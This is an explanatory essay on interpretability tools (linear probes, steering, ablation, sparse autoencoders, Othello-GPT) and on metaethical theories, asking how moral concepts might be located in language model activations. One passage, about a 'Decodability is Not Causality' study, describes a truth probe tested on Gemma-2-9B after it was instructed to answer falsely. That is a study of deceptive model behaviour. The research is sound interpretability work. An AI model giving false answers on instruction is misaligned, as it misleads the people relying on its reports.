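# What interpretability can reveal about how language models represent moral concepts

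## How researchers read and alter a language model's internal states

Language models are programs that learn to write by predicting text, and they handle moral words with ease. If asked whether it is all right to read a friend's diary, a model will probably call that wrong and explain why. Interpretability is the study of the internal states, or numbers, that a model computes on the way to such an answer. When a model calls an act wrong, the state behind the word might track something about the act, license further conclusions (such as that an apology is due), or both. Philosophers have criteria for each of these roles, but applying them requires finding the state first. Researchers have a small set of tools for this, most of them a line or two of arithmetic.

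### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To write longer passages, it adds a likely token to the text and repeats the process.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how a transformer gives each token a generic list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises based on the surrounding text. "Bank" starts with the same list in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans, and the two lists become different as the layers revise them. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation, written h below. Each activation has 768 numbers in BERT, an older and smaller model that fills in a blanked-out word instead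 of continuing a text, and thousands in recent models.

A layer adds to the activation it receives and never overwrites it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, give the rule for layer ℓ, which in words is:

h at layer ℓ = h at layer ℓ−1 + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's list of numbers separately. Both parts add their output to the list, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because the residual stream is a sum, an experimenter can add another term to it, and the later layers will process that term along with everything else.

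Interpreting a model's internal states also requires knowing how it was trained. A base model has been trained only to predict text, so it can continue a passage well but often fails to follow a request. Developers then train it further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, to produce an instruction-tuned model like the ones behind ChatGPT. The base model learned what "wrong" means from the way people write. Tuning pushes the model's answers towards what the raters preferred, so an internal state that represents a moral concept and appears only after tuning came from different training than one the base model already had.

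### Reading a property off an activation

Most work on moral concepts assumes the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a property as a direction in the space of activations. An activation's position along that direction then measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list many exceptions.

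One way to find a direction is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier. For a yes-or-no property it computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h means "multiply matching entries and add them up", and σ squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit a set of labelled examples, and w is then the direction. A cheaper way needs no training. Average the activations for examples that have the property, average those for examples that lack it, and subtract:

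v = mean(h with the property) − mean(h without it)

The vector v is the difference-in-means direction. To score a new activation h, researchers divide v by its length to get a unit vector u, then compute the projection s = h·u.

A toy example with three numbers per activation illustrates the procedure. Suppose two sentences with plural subjects give the activations (3, 1, 1) and (3, 3, 3), and two with singular subjects give (1, 0, −1) and (1, 2, 1). The averages are (3, 2, 2) and (1, 1, 0), so their difference is v = (2, 1, 2). Its length is √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the unit vector is u = (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). The plural examples project to 3 and 5 and the singular ones to 0 and 2, so a cut-off at 2.5 separates them. A new activation, (2, 1, −1), projects to (4 + 1 − 2)/3 = 1, on the singular side. Adding v gives (4, 2, 1), which projects to 4, on the plural side. If later layers use this direction,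 the model should now give "are" a higher probability than "is", instead of the reverse.

### Changing an activation

That last step was steering. In general,

h′ = h + αv

where the experimenter picks the strength α and lets the model run on from h′. Ablation takes the direction out:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

In the toy case, this lowers the new activation's projection from 1 to 0. Zero is still on the singular side of the cut-off, so the result depends on whether the experimenter first subtracts the overall average, which moves "neither" to zero. Subtracting the projection twice reverses it instead of removing it, and the activation lands at its mirror image.

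Probes and mean differences find only what someone has gone looking for. A sparse autoencoder starts from unlabelled activations. It is a second network that turns h into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, and the second penalizes having many entries active at once. Each entry of z is a feature with its own direction. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, but the name is a guess that needs checking. They make z longer than the list of numbers it encodes because models seem to represent more properties than they have numbers, so that a single number responds to several unrelated things. The method sometimes produces duplicate features, or a specific feature absorbs a general one, and the general feature then fails to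 activate when it should.

### Why a good probe is not enough

Suppose a probe picks out plural subjects almost perfectly. It may have found grammatical number. It may also have found the letter s.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's step-by-step reasoning would correct an answer. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by using only a surface cue, the state's position in the chain. To control for this, the paper also trained probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The probes trained on the true labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

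Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed such control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* because they were concerned that probes could memorise answers. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained probes to predict it. The labels have no relation to grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which label goes with each word. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's score on the real task is much weaker evidence about the model, since that probe could have learned nearly any set of labels.

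Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between a probe that finds structure and a probe that learns the task. A model computes its activations from the sentence, so they can't hold more information about the sentence than the sentence does. If the aim is to measure information, the best probe is the most accurate one, however complex. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that an encrypted document carries as much information about its topic as the plain text does, but is useless to a reader without the key. They argued for measuring the information that a simple function can extract. They also proposed giving the probe the word's identity and counting only what the activation adds. Their reply seems right for questions about what a state does inside a model, because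 the next layer is also limited in what it can extract.

Even a well-controlled probe can't show that a model uses the information the probe finds, because information can sit in an activation without affecting anything the model does later. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by erasing a property from BERT's activations and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. To erase a property, they trained a linear probe, projected out its direction, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the more common label, yet erasing that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Erasing coarse part of speech cut accuracy to 62%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 90%. Across six properties,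 probe accuracy had no detectable relation to how much word prediction depended on the property. The test only detects use from the erased layer onward, and Elazar and colleagues suspect that BERT had already used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

The comparison with random directions matters because repeated erasure can remove hundreds of directions, enough to damage the model whatever they encode. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran repeated erasure for fine-grained part of speech, and BERT's word-prediction accuracy fell to 15%. Removing as many random directions lowered it to 5%, so the first drop is not evidence that BERT uses part of speech. Projecting out differences of class means removed only 45 directions and left accuracy at 65%, against 94% after removing 45 random ones, which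 does support the claim that BERT uses the property.

### Subject and verb

The clearest evidence that language models use information they represent internally comes from grammatical number. The correct verb after "The key next to the cabinets" is "is", even though the nearest noun is plural, so a model that gets this right must somehow carry the number of "key" forward to the verb.

The effect of an intervention depends heavily on where it is made. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* that BERT encodes number along different directions for nouns and verbs. Erasing the noun encoding at the noun severely impaired number agreement, but erasing the verb encoding at the noun or the noun encoding at the verb had no effect. A researcher who took a direction from verbs and tested it on nouns would have wrongly concluded that BERT ignores number.

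Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, reversed the information about number in BERT's activations instead of erasing it. They took eight directions that together separate singular from plural and pushed the activations along them to the opposite side. The share of verbs BERT conjugated correctly fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy alone, because random damage would still leave about half the verbs correct. Applying the same push to words other than nouns and verbs did not harm BERT's predictions for those words, while a push along eight random directions made its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, about 53 times worse.

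Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a single such direction in each of six models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. His score is the probability that a model favours plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. The score stayed at 0.91 or above when he removed everything except that direction, fell to 0.25 or below when he removed only that direction, and fell to 0.10 or below when he reversed it. After "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. GPT-2 Medium produced "all men is created equal" when he steered it during free text generation.

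An ablation that changes nothing is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the state, because models keep spare copies. Schiffman also studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Reversing a small set of directions at the last token flipped the answer, but removing the same set left the model's behaviour largely unchanged. Performance fell towards chance only when he also removed directions at the repeated name.

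A single probe can pick up both information the model uses and information it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B, which had been instructed to answer falsely, and broke the probe's direction into sparse-autoencoder features. Only about 12% of the features most aligned with the probe were also among those to which the model's True-or-False answer was most sensitive. Ablating these shared features flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. On held-out statements, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%, so the difference is real but smaller than the first results suggested. Almost all the flips were from True to False, and removing the features made the model neither more accurate nor honest.

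Steering has similar limits. A push along one direction can change several properties at once, or produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model never uses on its own, and a direction that works on one set of prompts may fail on another. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering only as evidence of causal influence. Grammatical number is also an easy test case, since nobody disputes which verb is right. To label examples as morally wrong or not, a researcher has to decide whose judgments to use and which related properties, such as harm or an unpleasant tone, to hold fixed. The resulting direction will depend on those decisions.

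## Realist, expressivist and inferentialist accounts of moral words

Ana is about to pass on a story about a colleague's marriage when Ben tells her, "It is wrong to repeat the gossip." A researcher could use Ben's sentence as a labelled example without asking how it gets its meaning. Metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies the nature of moral talk and thought, has no agreed answer to that question. Realists think Ben has described the act. Expressivists think he has voiced an attitude towards it, closer to a desire than to a belief. Inferentialists think he has taken on commitments about how to reason from the facts to what Ana does.

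### Realism and the property that regulates a word

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism*, moral realism is the view that there are objective, mind-independent moral facts, meaning facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them. Boyd (1988), in *How to Be a Moral Realist*, gave a fuller definition:

1. Moral statements are true or false, at least approximately.
2. Their truth or falsity is largely independent of people's moral opinions.
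3. Ordinary moral reasoning, together with ordinary factual reasoning, is under many circumstances a reliable way to gain moral knowledge.

The clause about knowledge is the only one of the three that requires some moral statements to be true. Someone who thinks that no act is ever wrong could accept the other two, since "It is wrong to repeat the gossip" can be false whatever anyone thinks.

On a realist reading, Ben attributes a property, wrongness, to repeating the gossip, and he is right if the act has that property, even if the whole office approves of it. Boyd, a naturalist, expects wrongness to be a property that psychologists, historians and social scientists can study. An old objection is that no naturalistic phrase means the same as a moral word. For example, Ana can grant that the gossip will cause pain and still sensibly ask whether repeating it is wrong. Boyd agrees that moral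 words have no naturalistic definitions but denies that they need any to refer to natural properties. Similarly, people used the word "water" to refer to H2O long before chemists discovered that water is H2O.

On Boyd's account, a word refers to a property because the property influences how people use the word. Roughly, a term t refers to a property k when causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with t approximately true of k. Such mechanisms include using procedures that identify easy cases of k fairly accurately, passing down roughly true beliefs about k, and deferring to people who know more about it. Through these mechanisms, k regulates the use of t for as long as people use the word, though it may do so loosely. *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022) describes a simpler causal theory, in which "wrong" refers to whatever property people first gave that name to,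 provided each later speaker meant to refer to the same thing as the speaker before.

For Boyd, "good" refers to moral goodness only if at least some people are, in ordinary conditions, fairly good at finding out about moral goodness, and their use of the word reflects what they find. Causal influence alone is not enough, since a strict upbringing may cause Ben to say "wrong" often, but the word does not refer to strict upbringings. In *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*, Väyrynen points out that critics often overlook this condition. Väyrynen thinks it rescues Boyd's theory from Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment about two communities in which different properties regulate the word "good".

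Boyd also proposed an account of moral goodness modelled on health. Health is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because they support one another or because underlying mechanisms maintain them. Medical research has to discover what belongs in the cluster, and some people are neither clearly healthy nor clearly ill. Boyd thinks human goods such as friendship, cooperation, control over one's own life and artistic expression cluster in the same way, and that mutual respect, courtesy and political democracy help sustain the cluster. On his account, an act is morally good to the extent that it promotes these goods or the mechanisms that hold them together.

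Boyd works this out only for "good" and treats obligation as derivative, but he would probably say that repeating Ben's gossip is wrong because it damages friendship and mutual respect. If the story is mild and half the office already knows it, there may be no fact about whether repeating it is wrong. Boyd thinks a realist should expect such gaps, since such clusters have no sharp natural boundaries. He offers the account as a worked example of how realism could be true, and he admits that it rests on optimistic empirical claims about human beings.

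If Ben has stated a fact like any other, it is unclear why that fact should motivate Ana. Boyd lists this among the challenges to realism. Ordinary facts give people reasons to act only when combined with what they already want. If moral facts work the same way, a person, "or some thinking thing", could be fully rational, agree that repeating the gossip is wrong, and consider this irrelevant to deciding what to do.

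### Non-naturalism, error theory and cognitivism

Non-naturalist realists agree that Ben describes the act and may well describe it correctly. They think wrongness is a property of its own kind, which no empirical science could identify. On this view, the colleague's pain and the broken confidence make the act wrong, but its wrongness is something further. This explains why Ana's question stays open after she has granted that the gossip will hurt. It also makes Boyd's theory of reference hard to use, because a property that causes nothing can't regulate a word. Non-naturalists therefore need another explanation of how "wrong" comes to be about wrongness and how anyone finds out which acts are wrong. Philosophers have largely stopped requiring a causal link for knowledge, but according to *Getting a Moral Thing into a Thought* (2020), many still think non-naturalists have a serious problem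 explaining how moral beliefs respond to moral facts.

In his error theory (1977), J. L. Mackie accepted the realist view that ordinary moral statements purport to be about objective moral properties, but denied that any such properties exist (Warren, 2015, *Moral inferentialism and the Frege-Geach problem*). Such a property would have to be very strange, with a demand for action somehow built into it. On this view, Ben's sentence is meaningful but false, just as it would be false to call the colleague a witch. If Ana answers that she has a moral duty to tell everyone, that is false too.

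Cognitivists hold that moral judgements are beliefs, but they need not be realists. Mackie, an error theorist, is a cognitivist who would say that Ben believes the act is wrong and that Ben is mistaken. Relativists can be cognitivists too. If "wrong" meant "against the norms of this office", Ben would have a belief that could easily be true, but its truth would depend on what his colleagues accept. Boyd's kind of realism also requires some moral beliefs to be true independently of what people think.

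### Expressivism, from plain disapproval to moral truth

Boyd and Mackie both assume that Ben's sentence means what it does because it represents the act as having a property. Expressivists reject this assumption. Their predecessor was A. J. Ayer, whose emotivism (1936) gave "It is wrong to repeat the gossip" no more factual content than "Repeating the gossip? Boo!" Ayer did not think that Ben reports his disapproval. "I disapprove of repeating the gossip" is a statement about Ben that is true whenever he disapproves, but a boo is neither true nor false. Warren notes that people talk easily about moral mistakes, disagreement and improvement, and that Ayer's view makes it hard to see what they could be talking about.

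Later expressivists used the attitude to explain what a moral sentence means, instead of denying that it has content. In *Inferentialism as an Alternative to Expressivism*, Chrisman describes these attitudes as having a desire-like "direction of fit". If Ben believes that the colleague is divorced and she isn't, his belief is at fault and ought to change. But if he wants the gossip to stop and it doesn't, his desire need not be at fault, and the world would have to change to satisfy it.

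Allan Gibbard has given two accounts of the attitude. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), to think an act wrong is, roughly, to accept norms under which it is appropriate for the person who does it to feel guilty and for others to feel angry. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he explains the attitude as a plan. People can plan for situations they will never be in, so Ben can plan for being in exactly Ana's position. His judgement that she ought not to repeat the gossip amounts to a plan to keep quiet in that position.

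Gibbard gives these judgements a logic by pairing each complete way the world could be, w, with each complete plan for what to do in every possible situation, p. A judgement's content is the set of pairs that it leaves open:

- "The colleague is divorced" leaves open {(w, p) : the colleague is divorced in w}.
- "Ana ought not to repeat the gossip" leaves open {(w, p) : p rules out repeating it in Ana's situation in w}.

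The factual judgement restricts only the world, while the moral one restricts the plan. "Either the colleague has told everyone herself or Ana ought to keep quiet" leaves open every world-plan pair that satisfies at least one of its halves. This is how Gibbard approaches the Frege-Geach problem, the difficulty of saying what a moral sentence means inside a longer sentence, where nobody is expressing the attitude. Brown (2025), in *Moral inferentialism and moral psychology*, notes that other philosophers use standards, orderings or to-do lists instead of plans, and that one can use the formal apparatus without taking it to describe the speaker's mind.

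Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism starts from attitudes alone and tries to justify talk of moral truth and belief. Truth is the easier of the two. Suppose "It is true that repeating the gossip is wrong" adds nothing to "Repeating the gossip is wrong". Then anyone who accepts the shorter sentence can accept the longer one. A similar argument works for belief. Brown describes a minimal notion on which a state counts as a belief if a person can express it by sincerely asserting a sentence with the ordinary grammar of a statement, as Ben can with his disapproval.

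"Repeating the gossip would be wrong even if everyone approved of it" seems harder for a quasi-realist to explain, because it sounds like a declaration of realism. Blackburn treats it as one more moral claim, which expresses a further attitude. When Ben says it, he expresses disapproval of repeating the gossip and also of letting popular approval settle whether it is wrong.

A successful quasi-realist will therefore assert nearly everything a realist asserts, including "There are moral facts". They still disagree about how to explain the use of moral words. A representational theorist, in Warren's sense, must describe how people use "wrong" and then find the property that makes their statements true. A non-representational theorist tries to explain the same use without appealing to such a property. Asking Ben whether he believes in moral facts won't show which theorist has understood his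 words.

### Inferentialism and what speakers owe each other

Inferentialists also try to explain moral words without moral facts, but they start from what speakers can hold one another to. Brown sets out Robert Brandom's general theory, on which a claim's meaning lies in what would justify making it and what follows from it. Someone who says that Leo is a lion allows others to use this as a premise and accepts that they may ask for reasons. Anyone who grasps the claim can conclude that Leo is a mammal, even without the word "if". Having that word lets a speaker state the inference, "If Leo is a lion, then Leo is a mammal", so that others can dispute it.

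Brandom thinks that moral words do for practical reasoning what "if" does for reasoning about facts. Ana might go straight from "Repeating the gossip would gratuitously harm someone" to "I shall not repeat it". The principle "It is wrong to inflict gratuitous harm" puts that step into words, so that she and Ben can argue about it. Brandom calls this role "expressive", but he means that the words make an inference explicit, whereas expressivists mean that a speaker uses them to express an attitude.

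Chrisman's version covers both principles, which apply to a whole pattern of reasoning, and verdicts on a single act, such as Ben's sentence. He introduces it with an example from chess. A spectator who says "White always moves first" may be reporting a regularity, but the inventor of the game could use the same words to lay down a rule, and a teacher could use them to pass the rule on. Chrisman thinks the meaning of "ought" comes from uses like the inventor's and the teacher's, in which a speaker affirms that certain facts support an action, thought or feeling. He also counts statements that apply a rule to a case as uses of this kind.

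Chrisman writes about "ought", so suppose Ben had said that Ana ought not to repeat the gossip. He would be committed to there being facts that justify her keeping quiet. Once they agree that those facts hold, he has licensed her to keep quiet and can't consistently criticise her for it. If she asks why the facts justify silence, he owes her an answer. These commitments are public standings, like a debt, so Ben has them even if he was only trying to sound high-minded. But the licence looks too weak by itself, because "You may keep quiet" would also grant it, and Ben's remark was meant to count against Ana if she talks.

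Warren's rules for the moral "ought" supply some of what is missing. Applied to Ben's remark, they are:

- Others may infer that Ben has attitudes in favour of keeping quiet. These may include a motive to do so himself, a commitment to approve of people who do, and the belief that people ought to be motivated to.
- Others may infer that Ben has attitudes against repeating the gossip. He may have to feel guilty if he repeats it, disapprove of others who do, and perhaps punish them or press third parties to react.
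- If Ben has a disposition or commitment to approve and disapprove in these ways, he may say that Ana ought to keep quiet, unless something overrides his entitlement.

The force of these attitudes must not depend on anyone's particular desires or goals. By contrast, a chess teacher's "You ought to open some lines" applies only to people who want to win. Warren thinks moral talk serves to coordinate social behaviour, and he justifies the rules on that basis. A group also needs to be able to lift the pressure, so he adds a rule for permission, ¬O(¬φ) ↔ P(φ), which makes an act permissible exactly when it is not the case that one ought not to do it.

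The rule for when Ben may use "ought" begins with his own approval and disapproval, and doesn't mention the colleague or her marriage. In a footnote, Warren considers an additional rule, under which a speaker who recognises that an act humiliates a person simply for pleasure would be entitled to say that one ought not to do it. This rule lets a feature of the act justify the verdict directly, whereas under the original rule the justification depends on the speaker's attitudes.

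Incurvati and Schlöder, in *Inferential Expressivism and the Negation Problem*, combine the two non-representational approaches. They write + for assent to a proposition and D for disapproval of an act, and they give the meaning of "wrong" by a pair of rules. With g for repeating the gossip, these are:

- from D g, infer +wrong(g);
- from +wrong(g), infer D g.

Under these rules, Ben's assent commits him to disapproval, even if he doesn't actually disapprove of anything. The rules for an ordinary descriptive word lead from assent to one sentence to assent to another, as from "John is a bachelor" to "John is unmarried". The rules for "wrong" lead from assent to a different attitude, disapproval, and Incurvati and Schlöder find no other difference between moral and descriptive words. Ben's sentence expresses plain assent, as any other statement does, so "not" and "might" can work on it in the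 usual way.

### Whether inferentialism leads back to expressivism

Inferentialists have claimed an advantage in psychology because expressivists must describe a special mental state behind each moral sentence, while inferentialists need only say that moral sentences express beliefs. Brown objects that any theory of morality should also explain what moral thoughts consist in, since Ben can think that repeating the gossip is wrong without saying so.

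Brown considers which accounts of belief an inferentialist could use. The minimal notion of belief gives only a test for what counts as a belief, and expressivists accept the same test. An inferentialist could instead borrow a fuller theory. Chrisman suggests one on which a person believes something when attributing the belief is part of the best way to make sense of what the person does, thinks and feels. Brown replies that such theories distinguish beliefs by what they represent, and inferentialists have given up the claim that moral beliefs represent moral reality.

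Brown argues that being disposed to say sincerely that gossip is wrong is neither sufficient nor necessary for believing that it is. Ben may sincerely condemn gossip but spread it every lunchtime, because he is wrong about what he believes. Or he may have avoided gossip for years but need to think before he can say why, in which case he believed it was wrong before he was ready to say so.

Both cases suggest that a belief shows in conduct as well as speech. Brown concludes that if a moral belief doesn't represent anything, it must be distinguished by how it directs a person's actions and attitudes. Such a belief can explain why Ben feels guilty after repeating a story, or resents Ana for repeating one. But expressivists already hold that a moral judgement is a state that directs conduct and feeling without representing moral reality, so inferentialists who accept this account lose their advantage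 in psychology. Brown adds that if such states can also stand in logical relations, as inferentialists need them to, expressivists can use them to answer the Frege-Geach problem. He also asks why inferentialists would add a system of public permissions and entitlements if the states are enough to explain what moral sentences mean.

Brown argues against the claim that inferentialism is a better alternative to expressivism, but he does not claim to have refuted inferentialism. He has not built the theory of directive belief that both views would need, and he suspects that the best non-representational view will take something from each.

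An inferentialist can accept the directive psychology and still deny that it comes first in the order of explanation. On this view, Ben's state counts as believing "Repeating the gossip is wrong" if its links to his other thoughts, feelings and actions match what the public rules for that sentence prescribe. This would distinguish moral beliefs from one another without appealing to what they represent. Brown allows that the two views could share a psychology and differ over whether language explains thought or thought explains language, and he says the debate may have to be decided on that question.

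The public rules also cover insincere speech, which no psychological state can do. If Ben is insincere, he has no disapproval to express, yet Ana can still demand his reasons. That is a good argument for keeping commitments in an account of what people do when they speak. Commitments are less convincing as an account of what Ben thinks when he says nothing, and Brown's objection seems to hold there.

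### Facts, meaning and psychology

Realism and expressivism are claims about different things. Realism, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, is a claim about which facts there are. Expressivism is a claim about what gives moral sentences their meaning, and it usually comes with the psychological claim that moral judgements are not beliefs in the full sense. Kalderon (2007), in *Moral Fictionalism, the Frege-Geach Problem, and Reasonable Inference*, separates three claims that standard non-cognitivists conflate: moral judgement is an attitude more like desire than belief; moral utterances express that attitude; and moral utterances therefore have no moral subject matter to be right or wrong about. He argues that the claims are logically distinct, so the inference to the third needs its own argument.

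| Position | Are there mind-independent moral facts? | What explains the meaning of Ben's sentence? | What is Ben's judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd's naturalism | Yes, natural ones | The property that regulates the word | A belief |
| Non-naturalism | Yes, of their own kind | The property it describes | A belief |
| Error theory | No | The property it purports to describe | A false belief |
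| Quasi-realism | Yes, but they do not explain moral talk | The attitude it expresses | A desire-like attitude, also a belief in the minimal sense |
| Chrisman's inferentialism | The account does not need them | The public commitments Ben takes on | A belief |
| Incurvati and Schlöder | Neutral | Rules linking assent and disapproval | Assent, which commits him to disapproval |

An account's answer in one column does not determine its answers in the others. Incurvati and Schlöder explain "wrong" without mentioning moral facts, but they count their account's compatibility with moral realism as an advantage. Chrisman acknowledges that someone could accept his emphasis on commitments and also be a realist about which facts support which actions. Hybrid theorists such as David Copp say that Ben expresses both a belief and an attitude. Kalderon, himself a moral fictionalist, gives Ben's sentence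 the same content a realist would, but holds that people who accept such a sentence adopt an attitude other than belief.

The psychological question is the most open to direct evidence. If Ben's judgement turned out to move him to keep quiet without any separate desire, that would count against treating the judgement as an ordinary factual belief. It would not show that "wrong" fails to refer to a property, or settle whether repeating the gossip is wrong.

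## When an internal state tracks the world and when it licenses inferences

Researchers can't look inside Ben's head to see what lies behind his judgement about the gossip, but they can look at a language model's activations. Even so, a direction in those activations that separates wrong acts from innocent ones might represent wrongness, harm, harsh language or nothing at all. Machine-learning papers often make these possibilities harder to tell apart by calling any activation a "representation". Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for a state that stands in for something and thereby helps explain what a system does.

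### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned the stricter notion into tests that researchers can run. She divides a model at a chosen layer. Everything below it is the upstream system, which turns text into activations, and everything above it is the downstream system, which turns those activations into an output. On her proposal, a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

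1. Information: the activations carry information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for a particular input.

She offers these as building blocks for a theory of representation, since philosophers would fill in the details differently.

Information is a matter of how much an activation reduces uncertainty. If Z is the property and h the activation, their mutual information is

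I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose that half the cases in a test set involve harm and half don't. Without the activations, there is one bit of uncertainty about each case. A probe's average loss, a standard measure of how far its probabilities are from the true labels, can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains once h is known. If the probe's loss on new cases is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about harm.

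A researcher can test whether a model uses information by erasing it, as in amnesic probing, but Harding sets stricter conditions. The erasure has to make every plausible probe for the property less certain, because probes are only proxies for the later layers, and nobody knows how those layers read an activation. It also has to leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged, and it has to make the output worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model continues "The man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If removing number information moves both to 50%, the model was using it. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time, the intervention has disturbed something else, probably tense.

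No researcher can train a probe for every other property, so in practice this means checking a list of likely suspects.

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a hypothetical case in which BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A possible explanation is that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, a researcher changes the activation until the probes classify the word as a noun, leaving other properties alone. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the activation had misrepresented the word. If BERT instead had no representation of parts of speech, its activations would carry no information about them and there would be nothing to correct.

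### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts conditions close to information and use but rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants it because correct representations should help explain a model's successes and incorrect ones its failures. Yetman replies that a representation explains neither by itself. A traveller with an accurate map of Toronto will reliably get lost if they align its compass rose the wrong way round, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well by staying on them. The outcome depends on how the map is used as well as its accuracy, so Yetman sees no reason to make misrepresentation part of the test for representation.

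In a footnote, Yetman adds that knowledge can't be false. If Ana knows that her colleague is divorced, then the colleague is divorced, yet Ana's knowledge surely represents something.

The maps are a problem for Harding's test. Correcting the side streets would not improve the highway driver's journey, so the test would miss a real error. The maps are less of a problem for the criterion itself, which requires only that error be possible. The highway map meets it, since it gets most of Toronto wrong. The point about knowledge isn't decisive either. Ana's state counts as knowledge only because the colleague is divorced. If the colleague were still married, Ana could be in much the same state and be mistaken.

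The best reason to keep the criterion comes from an old puzzle about frogs, which Millière and Buckner retell. A state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee" and is never wrong. A moral direction could avoid error in the same way. Suppose it reads high for harmful acts and also for harmless acts that someone describes harshly. A researcher can call it a harm direction that makes mistakes or a "harm or harshness" direction that makes none, and the same readings fit both descriptions. Philosophers usually choose between such descriptions by asking what the state is supposed to respond to, given the history of selection that produced it, which for a language model is its training.

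Yetman lists four conditions that are together enough for a state to represent a feature. One of them, that the system's use of the state enables robust behaviour related to that feature, partly substitutes for the misrepresentation criterion. But someone still has to decide which behaviour is related to harm and which to harshness. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein also call the misrepresentation criterion redundant, though for a narrower purpose. They want to identify a model's beliefs about whether statements are true, and such beliefs already have a standard they can fail to meet. Moral directions have no agreed standard, so a researcher who studies one should say in advance which readings would be errors.

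Yetman's complaint about tasks seems stronger. Harding's criteria apply relative to a task that the researcher chooses, whereas a map of Toronto helps its owner travel between any two points in the city. A state that matters only when a model fills in a moral questionnaire would explain little about how the model treats people who ask it for help.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

The clearest case of a state that meets the criteria comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on which player holds which squares, and that can change every turn.

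Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it 20 million games of random legal moves and never showed it a board or the rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory can't explain this, because when they retrained the model without any game that opened at C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

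The activations carry information about the board. Li and colleagues trained a probe with a hidden layer that misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe trained on an untrained network. Their linear probes had error rates above 20%, and they concluded that the model doesn't store the board along simple directions.

Early linear probes of a model trained on Othello moves did poorly because they were trained to classify squares as black, white or empty. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) instead labelled squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, and its linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy. The model did represent the board linearly, but it encoded a slightly different property from the one people would naturally write down. Someone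 looking for a "wrongness" direction could likewise choose labels that don't quite match the property a model encodes.

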